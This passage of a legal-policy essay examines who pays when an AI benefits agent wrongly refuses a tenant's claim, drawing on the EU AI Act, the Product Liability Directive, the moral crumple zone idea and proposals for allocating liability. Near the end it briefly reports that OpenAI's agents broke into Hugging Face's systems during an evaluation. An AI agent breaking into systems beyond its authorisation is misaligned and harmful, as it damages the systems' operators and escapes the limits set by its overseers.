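Tracing a decision can lead to unfair blame. The log in the tenant's case shows that caseworker 14 signed, and at what minute, but it has no record of the manager who decided how long each check should take or the engineer who never tested the agent on irregular earnings. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in agent systems as a chain that runs from the user through the agent and its tools, sometimes with a human approval along the way. For a public office, the chain should also include the people who approved the purchase, the staffing and the training, because otherwise the person who is easiest to identify will probably get the blame.

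### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider (here, the supplier) and the deployer (the benefits office) of a high-risk system. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act.

| | Supplier | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test the agent against accuracy thresholds set in advance; have its conformity with the Act assessed | Assess the effect on fundamental rights; check that the agent is in the EU database |
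| Instructions | State the agent's accuracy and the known circumstances that reduce it | Follow them |
| Data | Train and test on suitable data | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant |
| Oversight | Build the agent so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Problems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall an agent that breaks the rules | Suspend use if the agent presents a risk, and report it |

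In the tenant's case, who broke the Act depends on what each side knew. The supplier is at fault if it knew that the agent mishandled irregular earnings and left this out of the instructions. The office is at fault if the instructions contained a warning and it never trained its caseworkers to look for the mistake. If nobody knew, the answer depends on whether the supplier's tests should have revealed the mistake.

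It is also possible that neither broke the Act. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", so some errors are lawful. An agent that is wrong in 5 per cent of its refusals, with a trained reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those errors, might meet that standard, and 40 tenants a month would still get wrong letters.

Under Article 25, the office itself becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose. A city that configured a general office assistant to decide benefit claims would take on all the provider duties in the left-hand column. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing.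 The supplier is exempt from this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, which suppliers of general-purpose tools have an obvious reason to do.

Most benefits agents will probably run on another company's language model. The provider and that company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The tenant will never see this agreement, but it may determine whether the supplier could have found the averaging mistake.

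Article 27 requires public bodies to describe, before they first use a system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, what will happen if it does, and how people will oversee the system. They must send the results to a regulator. Since the 2026 amendments, they may refer to sections of their data protection assessment instead of writing them again. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may not cover what happens to a tenant who is refused by mistake.

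None of these articles says who must compensate her.

### Software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for damage that defective products cause them, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. The recitals in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that this includes software that customers use over the internet, and that the law should treat an AI provider as a manufacturer.

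Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria had published a ministerial draft but had not sent a bill to parliament by mid-November. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the tenant might have to claim against the state for the delay.

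The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. If the office started using its agent earlier in 2026, the 1985 directive still applies, and it was never clear whether that directive covered software. A later update could bring the agent under the new rules if it changed the agent substantially, because the European Union's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. The same applies to an AI system that changes substantially by continuing to learn.

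### Getting at the evidence

A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the product is an AI agent, defect and causation could be nearly impossible to prove without the supplier's records, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once the tenant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the supplier to present the material in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the supplier may have to compile new documents from the evidence it has. A supplier that delivered a million unreadable log entries might therefore have to turn them into a document a judge could follow.

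The directive also lets a court presume facts that the claimant cannot prove:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
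| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the case is technically complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The supplier can try to rebut each presumption. Under the recitals, a claimant relying on the last one does not have to explain how the AI system works or why this makes the case hard to prove. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording with a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the two countries are allowed to set one.

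The second row of the table links liability to logging. The European Union gives a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of one that a court should presume defective. But this presumption applies only if logging is already required, and the AI Act may not require it for the office's agent until August 2030. Until it does, the supplier can omit the log without triggering the presumption.

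### What the directive leaves unpaid

The tenant's largest difficulty is the kind of loss she suffered. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Her depression and the €1,200 for treatment could therefore qualify, but the missed benefit and the cost of losing her flat would not.

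The supplier would also have several defences. It could argue that the harm came from information in a letter, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent's software calculated the tenant's entitlement and applied the wrong rule, but no court has settled whether this defence applies to benefits software.

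The supplier might then blame the caseworker. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so caseworker 14's failure to notice would not help the supplier if the agent was defective. However, courts consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it was defective. A supplier could state in its instructions that the agent is safe only if a trained person recalculates every refusal, then argue that the agent did everything a customer was entitled to expect.

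The supplier cannot use its contract with the office to limit what it owes the tenant under the directive. It also usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale, if an update under its control caused the defect.

The same gap for financial loss affects people who let agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive's ban on such terms would not help these clients, because the directive does not cover lost money.

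### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to work alongside national laws that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

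The European Parliament took up the issue again on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and that one compared a harmful AI model to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

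Kokalari's point is fair for duties of care, since the Act sets out in some detail what suppliers and users must do, but weaker for compensation, which the Act leaves to other laws. Still, reviving the old proposal would not have guaranteed the tenant her €2,400. It would have made fault easier to prove only where national law already allowed a claim. German law, for example, generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by a private company's carelessness.

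Her best way to get that money is probably a claim against the city under national rules on public liability. Many of these rules require proof that an official or the office was at fault, and the city would point to the signature, the ten minutes and the complete log.

| Loss | Amount | Likely route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed benefit | €1,800 | Appeal to the office | Somebody has to find the mistake |
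| Storage and temporary room | €2,400 | Claim against the city | Often requires proof of fault |
| Treatment for depression | €1,200 | Product liability claim against the supplier | Defect and cause, unless the court presumes them |

The tenant might also have a claim under the GDPR if the office broke it, for instance by relying on a fully automated decision without a legal basis. So the tenant might need an appeal and two or three lawsuits to recover €5,400, and many people would stop after the appeal.

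### The nearest human

If the city and the supplier both avoid blame, it may fall on caseworker 14. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person acts as a moral crumple zone when they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they only partly controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

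One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open and cooling water was escaping. But the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

Blame is less clear-cut in a more recent case, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. US accident investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the car's factory-installed emergency braking was off while the software drove. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. The test driver had been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to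 endangerment. Blaming her was reasonable, because she had neglected the one task she was there to do, but it was less reasonable that she alone faced criminal charges.

Before blaming a reviewer, an office or court should ask whether she could realistically have prevented the mistake.

| What she needed | Evidence | Caseworker 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per letter, compared with what tests show is needed | Ten minutes, enough to add up three payslips |
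| Information | What the screen showed before she signed | All three payslips, but only the January figure next to the limit |
| Competence | Training records; results on planted errors of the same kind | No training on irregular earnings |
| Authority | Whether the office accepts rejected letters without penalty | She could return a letter with one click |

She had the time and the authority, but nobody had taught her the rule, so the office is more to blame than she is. If she had completed the training and regularly caught planted errors of this kind, a careless signature could warrant a warning or more training. Signing without opening the file, or recording a check she never made, would be much more serious.

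Even a fully trained reviewer should not have to pay tenants herself. She misses 40 errors each month. If one in ten costs a tenant the same €3,600 that an appeal does not restore, she would owe €14,400 a month, several times her salary. She would protect herself by rejecting every letter that looked slightly doubtful, and the office would pay benefits to people who did not qualify.

German law already has a sensible rule for officials who breach a duty to a member of the public. The state or city generally pays the compensation, and it can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. The injured person gets a defendant who can pay, and the official still has a reason to check a decision before approving it.

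### Five ways to allocate the cost

A legislature that wanted the tenant to receive the whole €5,400 would have to choose who pays for it.

| Rule | Who pays in her case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controlled the risk | The supplier for the agent's design, the office for training and staffing | Both had some control, so they can blame each other |
| Whoever benefits | Mainly the office, which saves staff time, and the supplier, which earns the fee | Benefiting from a system does not mean being able to make it safer |
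| Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply | Probably the supplier | A court has to compare costs it may not know |
| Strict liability with insurance | The office or the supplier, whichever the law names, through its insurer | Insured parties may take less care |
| Joint liability | Either one pays in full, then recovers a share from the other | The richer party may pay for the other's mistakes |

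Legal economists often favour the third rule, which Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the benefits example, suppose the supplier could correct the treatment of irregular earnings for €20,000, which would remove 80 of the 100 wrong drafts each month. The reviewer would have caught 48 of those anyway, so the correction would save 32 tenants a month, or 384 in the first year, at about €52 each. The office could instead double the reviewer's time to ten minutes a letter. In the simple model of review, this would catch 24 more errors a month and take 167 extra hours. At €40 an hour, that is about €280 for each tenant saved. Under this rule, the supplier should therefore bear the cost of the mistake. If the mistake had happened because the office lost the February payslip, the office should bear the cost.

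A tenant can hardly be expected to make this calculation. Under strict liability she would not need to, because she would have to show only that the refusal was wrong and caused her loss. Strict liability would also be affordable here. If 480 refusals a year are wrong and one in ten causes €3,600 in losses beyond the missed benefit, those losses total €172,800, or €1.44 for each of the 120,000 decisions.

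An insurer could charge less to an office whose reviewers catch most planted errors, which would reward controls that work. So far, though, insurers have little data on such losses. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent, but one faulty update could cause thousands of wrong refusals in every city that uses the same agent.

Joint liability lets an injured person claim full compensation from one liable party, which then has to recover the other parties' shares. The European Union already applies this rule when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage. It would also suit the benefits office case well. The tenant would claim full compensation from the city, and the city, which has the log, the contract and the lawyers, would recover the supplier's share.

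### Should approved controls give protection from claims?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it took specified precautions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme followed a recognised standard. In June 2025 US senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill, the RISE Act, that would protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish technical details. The professional would remain responsible for the advice, so a doctor could take the blame for a developer's mistake.

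The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives organisations a reason to install controls before the law requires them. A supplier deciding now whether to build a tamper-evident log would know what it gets in return. Without such protection, a detailed log may seem risky because claimants could use it as evidence. A clear list of controls also helps small suppliers that cannot risk guessing what a judge will later call reasonable. It could also reduce the effect of hindsight, since judges who already know that a tenant lost her home may be too quick to decide that somebody should have seen it coming.

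The first objection to a safe harbour for offices with an approval gate and a log is that it would block compensation for all 40 tenants who still get a wrong refusal each month, because their letters passed through working controls. The cost of these errors would move from the offices to people who could not pay their rent.

The office would also have less reason to improve. If protection depended on having a reviewer, the office could get it most cheaply by having one person sign letters every few seconds. Approved lists also go out of date, and the companies that sell the listed controls would lobby to keep them listed.

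EU product liability law already rejects a general safe harbour for suppliers that follow safety rules. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, but following the rules is a defence only if doing so caused the defect. A supplier that installed every control the AI Act requires could still have to pay damages for harm caused by a defective agent.

Article 14 of the Convention requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, and under the ILC's Articles, a state cannot cite its own law as an excuse. If a national safe harbour protected the office but left a tenant with no remedy for a violation, it could put a state bound by the Convention in breach.

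A narrower version avoids most of these problems. Good controls could reduce fines and protect individual staff without limiting the tenant's right to compensation. The protection could also depend on results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, rather than on whether the office bought an approval gate.

Alternatively, a fund could pay the victims. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. In return, manufacturers have substantial protection from lawsuits. A levy of €1.44 on each benefit decision would cover the losses in the example and the cost of running the fund. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless suppliers the same, so the levy should rise with each supplier's error rate.

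### Proposals for AI agents

The benefits agent works for one office with one main supplier. Agents that act across many companies' systems are harder to fit into existing rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and generally covers only products that have reached the market or gone into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that includes testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has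 suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A rule for testing is easier to justify than most, since the developer chooses when and how to run the test, and the victim usually does not know it is happening.

For agents already in use, Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law on human agents, under which the person who appoints an agent often has to answer for what it does. Kolt warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as pay and supervision, may work poorly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. Holding the appointer responsible suits the benefits office fairly well, because it appointed the agent and gave it a task. It suits a private user less well if she asked an agent to book a flight and couldn't have known that it might break into the airline's website.

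In their proposal for law-following AI, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. This might give courts a clear standard for judging an agent's conduct. But an agent has no money to compensate victims, so a person or company would still have to pay. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose ways to link an agent's actions to an identifiable user or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.

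Identifying who caused a harm gets harder when agents delegate, and Nian and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved for outcomes involving several agents. Suppose the benefits agent passes its refusal to a correspondence agent from another supplier, which shortens the letter and cuts the sentence about averaging irregular earnings. The tenant then has no reason to suspect a mistake and misses the deadline to appeal. Two suppliers, a model developer and the office could argue for years about how to divide liability. If the law let her claim the full amount from the office, she could be paid before they settled that dispute.
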